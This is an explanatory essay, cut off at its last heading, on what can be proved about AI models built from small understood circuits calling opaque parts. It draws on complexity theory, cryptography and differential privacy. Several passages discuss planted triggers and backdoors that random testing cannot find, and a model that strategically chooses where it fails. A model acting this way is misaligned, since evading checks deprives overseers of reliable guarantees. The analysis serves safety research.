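# Reasoning about AI models whose overall structure is understood but whose parts are not

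## The question: a small understood circuit that calls opaque functions

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model gets from its input to its output. A large model is a neural network with billions of numerical weights. Training sets those weights automatically, so nobody wrote down the model's steps, and researchers have to recover them afterwards. They may well learn which steps a model takes, and in what order, without learning how any single step works. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, included this situation in a list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, in August 2025. The question is whether such partial understanding can support conclusions about safety.

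Interpretability research already produces partial accounts of models. Anthropic's researchers have traced the paths a model uses to plan a line of poetry or chain several facts together, but *AI Alignment Approaches* quotes them conceding that their method "only captures a fraction of the total computation", even on short prompts. Anthropic has also trained its model Claude to translate its own internal states into readable text. Such a translation may show what a step produced without showing how the network produced it.

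An opaque component is a part of a model whose inputs and outputs researchers can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand. The top-level circuit is the small structure they do understand, namely which components the model calls, in what order, and how it combines their outputs.

### Circuits, oracles and queries

The word "circuit" comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. A Boolean circuit computes one output bit from n input bits. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines it as a directed graph without loops, in which n starting points hold the input bits and every other point is a gate. The last gate gives the output. AND and OR gates have two incoming wires and NOT gates have one. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. *The New Complexity Landscape around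 Circuit Minimization* lists other reasonable measures of size, such as the number of wires or the length of a written description. A small circuit is a short description of a function whose full table could be very long. A function of 30 bits has a table of 2³⁰ rows, a little over a billion, but a few dozen gates can be enough to compute the output for every row.

An oracle is a function that an algorithm can call without access to how it is computed. Each call is a query. An oracle gate can have any number of input wires, and it returns the oracle's value on its input bits. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea for programs, where a program writes down its query and receives the answer in a single step.

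An oracle gate adds one to the size of a circuit, even if the function it calls is a network with a hundred billion weights. "Small" therefore describes only the part that somebody understands, and a very large model can have a small top-level circuit.

### A detector and an answerer

A hypothetical model has two components, a detector D and an answerer A. D reads the prompt x and returns 1 or 0. If D(x) = 1, the model refuses. Otherwise it returns A(x). Researchers know this rule for certain and can run D and A on any prompt, but both components are opaque.

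If a refusal is coded as a string of zeros, each bit of the model's output is the matching bit of A(x) AND (NOT D(x)). Computing one bit takes only four gates: an oracle gate for D, an oracle gate for A, a NOT and an AND. Neither oracle gate feeds the other, so the queries are what Chen and colleagues call nonadaptive. If the detector read the draft answer as well as the prompt, D(x, A(x)), the queries would be adaptive, because one would depend on the answer to the other. A mistake by A would then also change the input to D, which is why Chen and colleagues need a more complicated definition of what it means for two runs of an adaptive circuit to be close.

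The example is a caricature, but researchers do try to manipulate refusal inside real models. UK AISI's *Interpretability*, a companion list of problems, includes fine-grained control over refusal, which could be used to switch off leftover refusals while testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The example also makes the problem easier by assuming that the top-level rule is known. *Interpretability* warns that current methods for decomposing a network can yield classifiers with "holes" in them, so a researcher who believes she has found D may have found something that matches D only most of the time.

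### Worst-case and average-case guarantees

A worst-case guarantee is a statement that holds for every input, or for every behaviour of the opaque components. An example is "If D(x) = 1, the model refuses", which holds for every prompt and every pair of functions D and A.

An average-case guarantee holds for most inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, D might agree with a panel of human reviewers on 99.9% of prompts drawn from last month's traffic. A million such prompts would produce about 1,000 disagreements, but the percentage doesn't show which prompts they involve. If one prompt in 100,000 asks for help with a nerve agent, D could miss every one of those requests and add only about ten errors per million prompts. The guarantee also applies only to the stated distribution, and next month's users or a determined attacker may send quite different prompts.

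The research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team contains a sharper version of this worry. Learning theory usually treats the failures that remain after training as randomly distributed according to the data, but a sufficiently advanced model could strategically control where it fails. An error rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million, may be acceptable for a spam filter, but a model that could choose its failures might need only one to cause serious harm.

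People settle for average-case claims about an opaque component mostly because they can gather evidence for them by sampling prompts and counting errors. A worst-case claim about the same component covers far more inputs than anyone could try.

### The problem as UK AISI posed it

UK AISI's entry "Small Circuits on Top of Heuristic Functions" starts from the possibility that future techniques will yield "high-level circuit understanding of a model but without complete understanding of subprocesses", and proposes to model this as "a small circuit calling heuristic functions". The entry does not define "heuristic". The natural reading is a function that works well enough for reasons nobody has explained, which is close to an opaque component. The stated motive is that a number of existing safety tools might have this structure, and a theory of it could help to classify when those tools will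 work and when an interpretability result should be trusted.

The subproblems are a mixed bag. One is simply to find out which settings in AI safety fit the model at all. Another concerns backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. UK AISI observes that most encryption techniques require large circuits, and asks whether the existing results on how hard backdoors are to detect would change if the circuit were small. (An obvious worry is that the encryption could sit inside an opaque component, where its size costs nothing.)

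The rest of the entry is about "eliciting bad contexts", which means using information inside a model to find a context in which the model would behave maliciously. For the detector and answerer, that means finding a prompt x with D(x) = 0 and A(x) harmful. Finding x is hard, but it is easy to check a candidate by running the model on it and reading the output. *Eliciting bad contexts*, the forum post that set out the task, assumes that a solution would need access to the model's internals and concludes that none of the candidate approaches works yet. UK AISI asks whether the task is possible in a nontrivial way in any small-circuit setting. It also asks whether "susceptibilities", a tool from a mathematical theory of learning, could help identify which changes in training data would cause a given change in behaviour.

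UK AISI supports the proposal by claiming that the same framing has been a successful theoretical model in several areas, including differential privacy and statistical fairness. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change what a data analysis publishes. An analyst can run several private procedures in turn and bound the total loss of privacy by adding up the separate losses, without reading the procedures' code. Statistical fairness includes the study of predictions that must be accurate on average for many overlapping groups of people at once. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) describes these predictors as small circuits whose oracle gates compute tests such as group membership.

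The claim holds up as history but is weaker as a forecast for interpretability, because nobody in either field had to extract the small circuit from a trained network. The analyst wrote the top level of the analysis, and the theorem's proof constructs the predictor.

The entry was on a long list for applicants to the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. Several of the researchers behind the fund have since joined the founding team of Resolution, a nonprofit whose planned work includes complexity theory for AI oversight and "heuristic arguments" about what models know.

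### Two places where the small circuit can stand

According to the interpretability proposal, the small circuit is the model's own computation: the network actually calls D and A and combines their results by the refusal rule. This is a claim about a physical artefact, and it could be false.

In most of the existing theorems, the small circuit is an observer of something opaque or a substitute for it, rather than its top level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues study a debate in which one AI, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims and another, Bob, assigns probabilities to them. Their proof constructs Bob as a circuit of limited size that can query Alice at each of its gates. Alice stays opaque throughout, and the theorem does not assume that she has a simple top level.

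The stand-ins of Casacuberta and colleagues are a step further from the model's own workings. For any target function g and family of tests, a theorem called the regularity lemma guarantees a simple function h that none of the tests can distinguish from g by more than a small margin, on average over inputs. The oracle gates in the circuit for h call the tests, not pieces of g, so the circuit diagram doesn't show how g works.

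(The oracle need not be a piece of AI at all, either. In the work of Chen and colleagues the circuit represents a task, the function behind the oracle gates is human judgement or a database such as the web, and the AI is an untrusted prover outside the circuit, trying to convince somebody that the task came out a certain way.)

A theorem about observers or stand-ins does not automatically apply to the model's own circuit. One reason is that stand-ins are so common. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) states that the lemma covers every function "no matter how hard to compute", so well-organised and disorganised networks both have stand-ins. The existence of a stand-in is therefore no evidence about which kind of network a researcher is studying.

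The stand-in can also bear little resemblance to the original function. Suppose g assigns each input a 0 or a 1 by a coin flip, made once and then fixed. The constant function h(x) = 1/2 is off by one half on every input, but simple tests cannot tell the two apart because they compare averages over large sets of inputs, where the errors cancel. *Supersimulators* (2025) covers much stronger tests, proving that stand-ins exist that fool even distinguishers polynomially larger than themselves. But the guarantee is still for random inputs, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks, which are chosen deliberately.

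If the refusal rule is the model's own computation, researchers can also use it to predict the effects of interventions. For example, they can predict that the model will return A(x) on every prompt if they force D to output 0. A stand-in matched only to the unaltered model doesn't justify that prediction, however well it imitated the model before the change.

The two uses can overlap. A researcher who knows the model's own top level might swap the opaque detector for a simple stand-in and check whether the whole model still behaves the same. But the theorem applies only if the family of tests includes everything the rest of the model does with the detector's output, and the prompts come from the distribution the stand-in was built for.

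### What one might want to conclude

Someone responsible for the detector-and-answerer model could want any of the following, and they differ a great deal in what they require.

- Whenever D(x) = 1, the model refuses. This follows from the top-level circuit alone.
- The model never gives an answer that A would not have given to the same prompt. This also follows from the top level, and like the statement about refusals it makes no mention of harm.
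- A harmful answer requires two things at once, a miss by D and a harmful output from A. Again the top level is enough. How often the two coincide is another matter, and depends on both components and on the prompts.
- On ordinary traffic, harmful answers are rarer than some stated rate. This is an average-case claim, and sampling can support it.
- The model refuses every dangerous request. Here somebody has to know that D returns 1 on all of them, including phrasings that no tester has thought of. (Or that D returns 1 on everything, which would be safe and useless.)
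- The model has no trigger, meaning no odd string that switches D off or turns a harmless-looking A malicious. The top-level circuit is identical with and without one.
- With D forced to 0, the model shows everything that A can do. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would want this, and it depends on the top-level account being true of the network under intervention as well as in normal use.
- If a prompt exists that draws out a harmful answer, some affordable procedure will find it.

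One view is that the top level alone can provide real safety guarantees if engineers choose a top level whose good properties hold whatever D and A compute. Complexity theorists and fairness researchers use stand-ins to give guarantees that hold on average over a stated distribution and against a stated class of tests. The objection to both is that the danger comes from what D or A does on rare inputs that a hostile designer or the model itself may have selected, and that explaining how the parts fit together does not reduce that danger.

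## What can be proved about a program without opening its subroutines

We can prove, without opening D or A, that the model refuses whenever D(x) = 1. Proofs of this kind go back to mathematical logic in the 1930s, and complexity theorists have since learned much about what such proofs cannot establish.

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing imagined a machine with "a kind of oracle" for answering a certain class of questions about whole numbers. He said nothing about how the oracle worked except that it could not be a machine. An oracle machine follows an ordinary table of rules until it reaches one special state. The oracle's answer then determines which of two states comes next, and the ordinary rules resume.

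Turing proved that no oracle machine can decide, for every oracle machine, whether that machine prints 0s and 1s forever. If one could, we could use it to list all the machines that print forever and build a new machine whose nth digit is the opposite of the nth digit printed by the nth machine on the list. The new machine also prints forever, so it is on the list, say in Kth place. Its Kth digit would have to be the opposite of itself. Turing took this argument from his earlier work on machines without oracles. It doesn't depend on the oracle's answers, so it works for every oracle. Complexity theorists say that such a proof relativizes, meaning that it stays valid when every machine in it gets access to the same oracle.

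Oracle machines also define precisely what it means to solve one problem with the help of another, which theorists call a reduction. Suppose a program has to find a setting of 30 on-off switches that satisfies a list of conditions. It can call a subroutine that takes a setting of the first few switches and reports whether any successful full setting begins that way. The program first checks that a solution exists. Then it tries the first switch on, leaves it on if the subroutine returns yes, turns it off otherwise, and moves to the next switch. It needs 31 queries, while trying every setting could take 2³⁰ attempts.

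The guarantee holds for any subroutine that answers correctly, whether a lookup table or a neural network. It doesn't cover a subroutine that sometimes answers wrongly. In that case the program can at least test its final setting against the conditions, which is a simple case of program checking.

### Two oracles that give opposite answers

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The switch problem is in NP because a successful setting serves as that evidence. Whether P equals NP is the central open question of complexity theory.

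In *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (1975), Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different.

P and NP can be made equal by giving machines an oracle so powerful that having evidence no longer helps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Let the oracle A be a hardest problem in PSPACE, meaning that every problem in PSPACE can be converted into it in polynomial time. *Lecture on Relativization* (Katz, 2008) gives the proof in two steps. First, a machine with polynomial memory can try every possible piece of evidence in turn, reusing the same memory, and can work out A's answers itself, so everything in NP with oracle A is in PSPACE. Second, a polynomial-time machine with oracle A can solve any problem in PSPACE by converting it into a question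 for A, so P and NP are equal with this oracle.

The second oracle, B, is a set of strings, and a program can query whether a given string is in it. The problem is to decide whether B contains any string of exactly n bits. This is in NP with oracle B because, if such a string exists, one query can verify that it is in B.

Let M be any deterministic machine that makes at most p(n) queries, and let n be large enough that p(n) is less than 2ⁿ. We run M and answer "not in B" whenever it queries an n-bit string. If M outputs that B contains an n-bit string, we leave B without one. If M outputs that B doesn't, we add an n-bit string that M never queried. M is wrong either way, and it would behave the same way with the finished oracle, because it never queried any string we added.

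A machine limited to n³ queries cannot query every string of length n = 10, because it can make only 1,000 queries and there are 1,024 strings. At n = 30 it can query 27,000 of 1,073,741,824 strings, or about 0.0025%. To build a single oracle on which every polynomial-time machine fails, Baker and colleagues take the machines one at a time and give each its own value of n. They space these values so widely that a string added to the oracle for a later machine is too long for any earlier machine to have queried.

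A relativizing proof that P = NP would also prove the two classes equal with oracle B, where they differ. A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would fail in the same way with oracle A. So no argument that treats computation as a series of steps and answers, without looking inside them, can settle whether P = NP. Baker and colleagues doubted that arguments like Turing's would be enough, and thought studying "natural, specific decision problems" offered a better chance than general constructions.

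None of this is evidence about which answer is true. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994) mentions early speculation that such questions might be impossible to settle from the axioms of set theory, an idea most researchers have dropped. Fortnow also warns against judging the answer by what holds for most oracles. P and NP differ for almost every randomly chosen oracle, but a random oracle contains a great deal of information that a problem can be designed to exploit, and an ordinary computer has no such information.

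The same method can test safety arguments. Suppose someone argues from the top-level circuit, without using any fact about D, that the detector-and-answerer model has no trigger. The argument would also apply to a detector D′ that agrees with D except on one dangerous prompt, where it returns 0. If A gives a harmful answer to that prompt, the model with D′ has a trigger, so the argument is invalid. Any valid argument for that conclusion must use a fact that is true of D and false of D′.

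### A proof that needs more than the answers

Complexity theorists have proofs that escape the barrier. The best-known example concerns interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier of a claim by answering the verifier's randomly chosen questions. In the 1980s Fortnow and Michael Sipser built an oracle for which some claims of the form "no evidence exists" have no interactive proof. They conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. In 1989 Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan proved the conjecture false. Adi Shamir then extended the result to IP = PSPACE, which means that interactive proofs cover exactly the problems solvable with polynomial memory.

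The proofs turn logic into algebra. NOT d becomes 1 − d, and a AND b becomes a × b, so the refusal rule A(x) AND (NOT D(x)) becomes a(1 − d). When a = 1 and d = 0, this gives 1, which matches the logical rule. When a = 3 and d = 5, it gives −12, which has no logical meaning, but a prover can still state it and a verifier can check it.

The extra inputs help because two different polynomials of degree k in one variable can agree on at most k points. If a prover misstates a polynomial of degree 10 and the verifier picks a test point at random from a million, the false version has at most a 10 in a million chance of passing. If the verifier could choose only 0 or 1, the false version could pass every time.

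This translation fails at an oracle, because an oracle has answers only for strings of bits and no formula to extend to other numbers. Fortnow showed that the missing formula accounts for the failure. He built an oracle from an arbitrary set of strings that also returns the values of a suitable polynomial extension, and IP = PSPACE holds for that oracle. The proof requires a richer kind of query and an oracle with the right algebraic structure to answer it, but no understanding of how the oracle works.

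This leaves room for methods between pure testing and full understanding, although the trick doesn't transfer to neural networks. A network computes with real numbers, so researchers can feed it internal values that no actual prompt produces. But its outputs on those values generally don't follow a low-degree polynomial, so a few random checks don't determine its other outputs.

The richer queries also have limits. In *Algebrization*, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that all the known results based on this translation still hold when the machines get a polynomial extension of the oracle, and that no argument with this property can settle P versus NP. The most recent related progress is on a specific problem of the kind Baker and colleagues recommended. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that circuits built from addition and multiplication need more than polynomial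 size to compute the permanent, a function of a matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have considered this a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

### Black boxes in cryptography

Cryptographers usually build one tool out of another. *Non-Black-Box Techniques in Cryptography* (Barak, 2003) defines using a program as a black box as running it on chosen inputs without examining its code. In a black-box reduction, the new tool uses the old one as a black box, and the security proof shows how to break the old tool by using any successful attack on the new one, also as a black box. The reduction therefore still works if the old tool is implemented differently, and it covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

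Impagliazzo and Rudich's *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* (1990) showed that this generality limits what can be proved. A one-way permutation is a reshuffling of the n-bit strings that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Black-box methods can use it to build private-key encryption, digital signatures and fair coin-flipping by telephone. Cryptographers had failed to get secret-key agreement from it, in which Alice and Bob start with no shared secret and agree on one over a public channel while Eve listens.

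Impagliazzo and Rudich gave Alice, Bob and Eve an oracle for a completely random permutation, which is as hard to reverse as a permutation can be, and proved that if P = NP, Eve can break every key-agreement protocol in this setting. At each round, she simulates a random run of Alice (or of Bob, if it is his turn) that fits the conversation so far, then puts the simulated party's queries to the real oracle. The secret can be treated as a query that both Alice and Bob make, so Eve wins if she collects every query they have in common. For a protocol of n rounds and a permitted failure probability δ, she repeats the procedure 3(n/δ) ln(2n/δ) times per round. With ten rounds and δ = 0.1, that is 1,590 repetitions per round.

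A black-box proof that one-way permutations are enough for key agreement would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. The result still allows weaker protection. Ralph Merkle had already proposed a scheme in which Eve's work grows as the square of Alice and Bob's, so if they make a million calls, she has to make about a trillion.

Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one construction that the barrier does not cover, an identification scheme in which each person picks a secret x, publishes f(x), and later proves knowledge of x without revealing it. The proof is about the individual steps in computing f, so it needs a circuit for f, and a black box that returns the right values is not enough.

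### Using code without understanding it

In 2001 Boaz Barak found a way to use a program's code without understanding how the program worked. He was studying zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers show that a protocol reveals nothing else by constructing a simulator, an algorithm that produces a convincing record of the conversation without knowing the prover's secret. Almost all earlier simulators ran the verifier as a black box and "rewound" it to try again whenever they could not answer its question. *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier* (Barak, 2008) compares this to editing a film of a poor basketball player so that he seems to score ten times in a row.

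Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk had proved that black-box simulators cannot handle protocols with a fixed number of rounds in which the verifier only sends random strings, except for problems that are easy anyway. Barak's protocol has both features. In outline:

1. The prover sends a sealed commitment to a program. An honest prover seals a meaningless string.
2. The verifier sends a long random string r.
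3. The prover shows that either the original claim is true or the sealed program outputs r, without revealing which.

A cheating prover would have to commit to a program that predicts r before the verifier chooses r. The simulator has the verifier's code, so it commits to that code. The code outputs r when given the messages the verifier received, because the verifier produced r by running it on those messages.

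The simulator transforms the verifier's code mechanically, without any analysis of what the code does, and Barak remarks that no true reverse-engineering takes place. He concludes that black-box impossibility results "cannot serve as strong evidence toward real world impossibility results". This is encouraging for anyone who has a model's weights but can't interpret them. However, Barak designed his protocol so that having the code would be useful, and his theorem guarantees that the prover's secret is protected without establishing that the verifier's program is harmless.

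### How many clean tests a failure rate takes

Testing is the black-box method that people actually use on AI models, and its power is easy to calculate. Suppose a component fails on a fraction p of inputs, and testers draw m inputs independently from the same distribution. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)ᵐ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

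(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/m.

| Tests, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that this many tests reveal a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% |

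Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. If one of those tests failed, we could rule out only rates above roughly 1.6 in a million. At a rate of one in a million, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would still fail 100 times a day.

Random testing takes even more prompts when the dangerous inputs are rare. If nerve-agent requests again make up one prompt in 100,000, showing that D misses fewer than 1% of them takes about 300 such requests, and a random sample would need about 30 million prompts to contain that many. Testers can write the 300 requests themselves, but the bound then applies to requests like theirs, which may differ from an attacker's.

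Random tests have almost no chance of finding a failure that someone has confined to one chosen input. If the trigger is a particular string of 100 bits, m different random tests find it with probability m/2¹⁰⁰. A billion tests a second for a century would have about one chance in 400 billion of finding it. The 3/m bound is still correct, because the failure rate on random inputs is tiny.

This is the marked-string construction with testers in place of the machine M. Baker and colleagues choose the marked string after seeing M's queries, much as a developer who knows a fixed test suite could place a failure outside it. Keeping the tests secret and random removes that advantage, but the testers' chance of finding the failure is still only m in 2¹⁰⁰.

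### How far a trained component resembles an oracle

Baker and colleagues allow every possible oracle, but a real component is far more limited. A complete table for a yes-or-no function of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ entries. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each can be described in only 1.6 trillion bits, so it can represent only a tiny fraction of such tables. Unfortunately, the dangerous case, checking whether an input equals one fixed 100-bit string, takes at most 199 AND and NOT gates, which any large network could accommodate.

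The availability of the weights makes more of a difference. With queries alone, finding the trigger takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, and no breakthrough in algorithms could change that. With the weights, the task becomes a search problem of the NP type, provided that some efficient program can recognise a harmful output. If P equalled NP, the switch-by-switch method would find a trigger, or establish that none of a given length exists, in time polynomial in the size of the network. Most complexity theorists believe P ≠ NP. But that would only mean that no method works efficiently on every network, and the networks people actually train could be easier than the worst case. (They could also be harder than they look, if someone has planted an undetectable backdoor.)

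Training also affects where a component fails. A failure caused by a gap in the training data probably affects many similar prompts, since nothing in ordinary training singles out one string among 2¹⁰⁰. Random testing has a reasonable chance of finding such a failure, and testers who find one bad prompt can look for others nearby. They can't count on either method to find a trigger that someone trained in on purpose, or the failures of a model that controls where it fails, which is the case that worries UK AISI.

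## Guarantees that hold whatever the opaque part does

Engineers don't have to find every trigger in a component if the top level makes the triggers irrelevant. Data privacy researchers have built such systems since the 2000s. These systems let strangers run arbitrary programs on confidential records, and provably protect the records even if a program's author meant to expose them.

### Differential privacy

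Suppose a hospital holds 100,000 patient records, including Alice's, and an outside analyst wants to publish a statistic about them. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

Let E be the results that would lead Alice's insurer to raise her premium, and suppose they have a 10% chance of occurring if the hospital swaps her record for a blank one. With δ = 0, using her real record can raise that chance to at most 11% when ε = 0.1, and to at most 27% when ε = 1. δ allows for outright failure, so it has to be tiny. An algorithm that published one randomly chosen patient's entire record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/100,000.

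The standard way to meet the definition is to add noise. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) first set out this method in 2006, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. The sensitivity of a statistic, Δ, is the most that a change to one record can move it. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε, whose density at z is proportional to exp(−|z|/b). Moving the true value by Δ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(Δ/b) = exp(ε), which proves that the method meets the definition.

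Two theorems make the definition useful for building systems. Post-processing means that anything computed from a private output, without using the data again, is private with the same ε and δ. This holds because the definition covers every set of outputs, including any set that leads to a particular later decision. Basic composition means that an (ε₁, δ₁)-private analysis followed by an (ε₂, δ₂)-private one is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-private in total, even if the analyst chose the second after seeing the result of the first. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each therefore have a total ε of at most 1.

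### Running an opaque program on private data

Adding the right amount of noise requires knowing the sensitivity, and nobody knows the sensitivity of an opaque program. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, a full version of a 2007 conference paper, got around this with a method called sample-and-aggregate. Mohan, Thakurta and colleagues (2012), in *GUPT*, built a working system on a simpler variant. For the hospital's records and an opaque program f, the variant works like this:

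1. Split the 100,000 records at random into 100 disjoint blocks of 1,000.
2. Run f separately on each block.
3. Clip the outputs to the range from 0 to 1, so that −3 becomes 0 and 40 becomes 1.
4. Average the 100 clipped values, add Laplace noise of scale 0.01, and publish the result.

Alice's record is in only one block, so replacing it changes at most one of the 100 values, and clipping limits that change to 1. The average therefore has a sensitivity of 1/100 whatever f computes, and noise of scale 0.01 gives ε = 1. The noise is smaller than 0.03 about 95% of the time.

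Suppose the analyst is malicious, and f returns 1 if its block contains Alice's record and 0 otherwise. The average before noise is 0.01 if she is a patient and 0 if she isn't. The number the hospital publishes would be useless, but someone who started at even odds could never become more than 73% sure that she is in the data, and no other choice of f could raise that limit.

This protection reduces accuracy even for an honest analyst. Each run of f uses only 1,000 records, so its estimate is rougher than one from the full data. Fewer, larger blocks would improve the estimates but make the average more sensitive, so it would need more noise. Some outputs, such as the centres of clusters in the data, can't sensibly be averaged. For these, Nissim and colleagues use overlapping random samples and a more elaborate way of combining the results.

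The proof also assumes that f affects the outside world only through its clipped output. A program that could save data for its later runs might find Alice in block 17 and return 1 on every block after that, moving the average by most of its range. It could also signal her presence by taking an hour to finish. Mohan and colleagues therefore run the untrusted program in isolated chambers and defend against timing attacks. The clipping range can leak information too, for example if the hospital sets the upper limit to its richest patient's income.

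### Privacy wrappers and what they cost

*Differential Privacy for Black-Box Statistical Analyses* (Kohli and Laskowski, 2023) introduced the term "privacy wrapper" for an algorithm that makes the output of any untrusted script differentially private. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2025) showed how accurate a wrapper can be and how many times it has to call the script. Its wrappers run the script on the full dataset and on versions with up to λ people removed. They never add invented people, because there could be infinitely many possible records to try.

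In one setting the analyst supplies only f and a finite list of values it may return. The wrapper for this setting, Sens-o-Matic, builds on an older mechanism that is private only for monotone functions, meaning functions that never decrease when someone adds a record. An untrusted f may not be monotone, so the wrapper replaces it with

g(x) = the largest value of f on any subset of x with at least ℓ records

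Adding a record to x can only add subsets to choose from, so g is monotone whatever f is. The wrapper uses a noisy count to set ℓ slightly below the size of the dataset. With high probability, the published value lies between the smallest and largest values that f takes when the wrapper removes up to λ people from the dataset.

This range can be narrow even for statistics with unlimited sensitivity, such as an average, which a single added record can move by any amount if its value is extreme enough. If 1,000 patients' ages span 80 years, removing any 14 of them moves the average age by at most 80 × 14/986, or about 1.1 years.

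In the other setting, the analyst also claims a bound c on how much one record can change f. Privacy must hold even if the claim is false. If the claim is true on the datasets it examines, the Subset-Extension wrapper adds noise of scale proportional to c/ε. This is the best possible up to a constant factor, and matches what a curator could achieve by reading the code and proving the bound.

Both wrappers can require a very large number of calls, because λ must grow roughly as (1/ε) log(1/δ) or, in Sens-o-Matic's pure version (where δ = 0), with the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. If the constant were 1, λ would be about 14 for ε = 1 and δ = one in a million. With 1,000 records, there are about 167 million ways to remove up to three and more than 10³¹ ways to remove up to 14.

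Linder and colleagues also proved that no wrapper can do much better, even if it can run f on any dataset. If f takes very different values on two nearly identical datasets, a private algorithm must be inaccurate on at least one of them. A wrapper that is accurate on well-behaved functions must therefore detect when f isn't well behaved, and a malicious author can hide the misbehaviour in a few of the many subsets. Sample-and-aggregate makes only 100 calls because it doesn't provide this kind of accuracy.

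### Test accuracy, prove privacy

Many useful analyses involve problems that are hard in the worst case, such as finding the rule that misclassifies the fewest patients. In practice, people solve them with heuristics that usually work. In *How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy*, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) allow accuracy to depend on the heuristic, because an analyst can measure accuracy on the data at hand. But "privacy guarantees cannot be evaluated empirically, and must be proven", so they want privacy to hold even if the heuristic fails or an adversary controls it.

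A heuristic is certifiable if it either returns a correct optimum or reports failure. Many solvers for integer programming and for logical constraints are certifiable. Logistic regression, when used to find the rule with the fewest errors, is non-certifiable because it can return a worse rule without reporting failure. An algorithm is robustly private if its privacy holds for every heuristic, and non-robustly private if the privacy proof needs the heuristic to behave like a perfect oracle.

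The basic learning algorithm is non-robustly private and uses a separator set, a collection of m examples such that any two different rules disagree on at least one of them. For rules of the form "the patient has all of these features", with d possible features, d examples are enough. The algorithm adds these examples to the real data with random weights drawn from a Laplace distribution of scale m/ε, then calls the oracle to find the best rule. With ten features, 100,000 records and ε = 1, there is a 95% probability that the chosen rule's error rate is within about 1.1 percentage points of the best possible.

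Privacy holds because replacing Alice's record changes the error count of any rule by at most 1. If a rule won before the change, shifting each random weight by 1 in the right direction makes it win again. Each shift changes the probability density by a factor of at most exp(ε/m), so all m shifts together change it by a factor of at most exp(ε). This argument fails if the oracle doesn't return the true winner. An adversarial heuristic could return one rule when Alice's record is present and another when it isn't, which would reveal whether her record is there despite the random weights.

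Discarding the runs that report failure doesn't fix this, even with a certifiable heuristic, because the heuristic might fail more often when Alice is in the data. Measuring the failure rate first doesn't either, since her record could change that rate by any amount. Neel and colleagues convert a non-robust algorithm into a robust one as follows:

1. Split the data at random into K parts.
2. Run the algorithm many times on each part, with a much smaller ε, and reject the part if the heuristic fails even once.
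3. Count the surviving parts, add Laplace noise, and stop if the noisy count is too low.
4. Otherwise choose a surviving part at random and publish one of its results.

Alice's record can change the count by only 1, which the noise hides. Her record can also determine whether her part survives, which would reveal information about her if some result could come only from that part. The smaller ε prevents this by making any given result equally likely on every part, up to a constant factor.

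The conversion works only for certifiable heuristics, and its running time grows roughly as 1/δ. With the constants in the published theorem, setting ε = 1 and δ = one in a million requires about 1,100 parts and 255 million runs on each, or about 280 billion in total. Neel and colleagues thought the 1/δ factor would be hard to avoid without further assumptions about how the heuristic fails.

An earlier algorithm, DualQuery, avoids the problem by never giving the hard computation any private data. The heuristic can then fail in any way without revealing anything, but the running time grows with the number of statistics the output has to match, so DualQuery can't handle very large sets of statistics.

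Neel and colleagues also found a limit on a broad type of private learner, which adds random amounts to the rules' error counts and picks the rule with the lowest total. For some classes of rules, a learner of this type that runs in polynomial time with an oracle must add amounts at least as large as some fixed power of the number of rules. Without the time limit, amounts of about the logarithm of that number would be enough. If the power were one half, a learner with 2⁶⁰ rules would have to add amounts of around a billion to error counts that can't exceed the number of patients. The proof turns any private learner of this type into an algorithm for making predictions one at a time, a task that Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren had already shown to be slow even with an oracle. Neel and colleagues left open whether other types of private learner could do better.

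### Checking answers and correcting them

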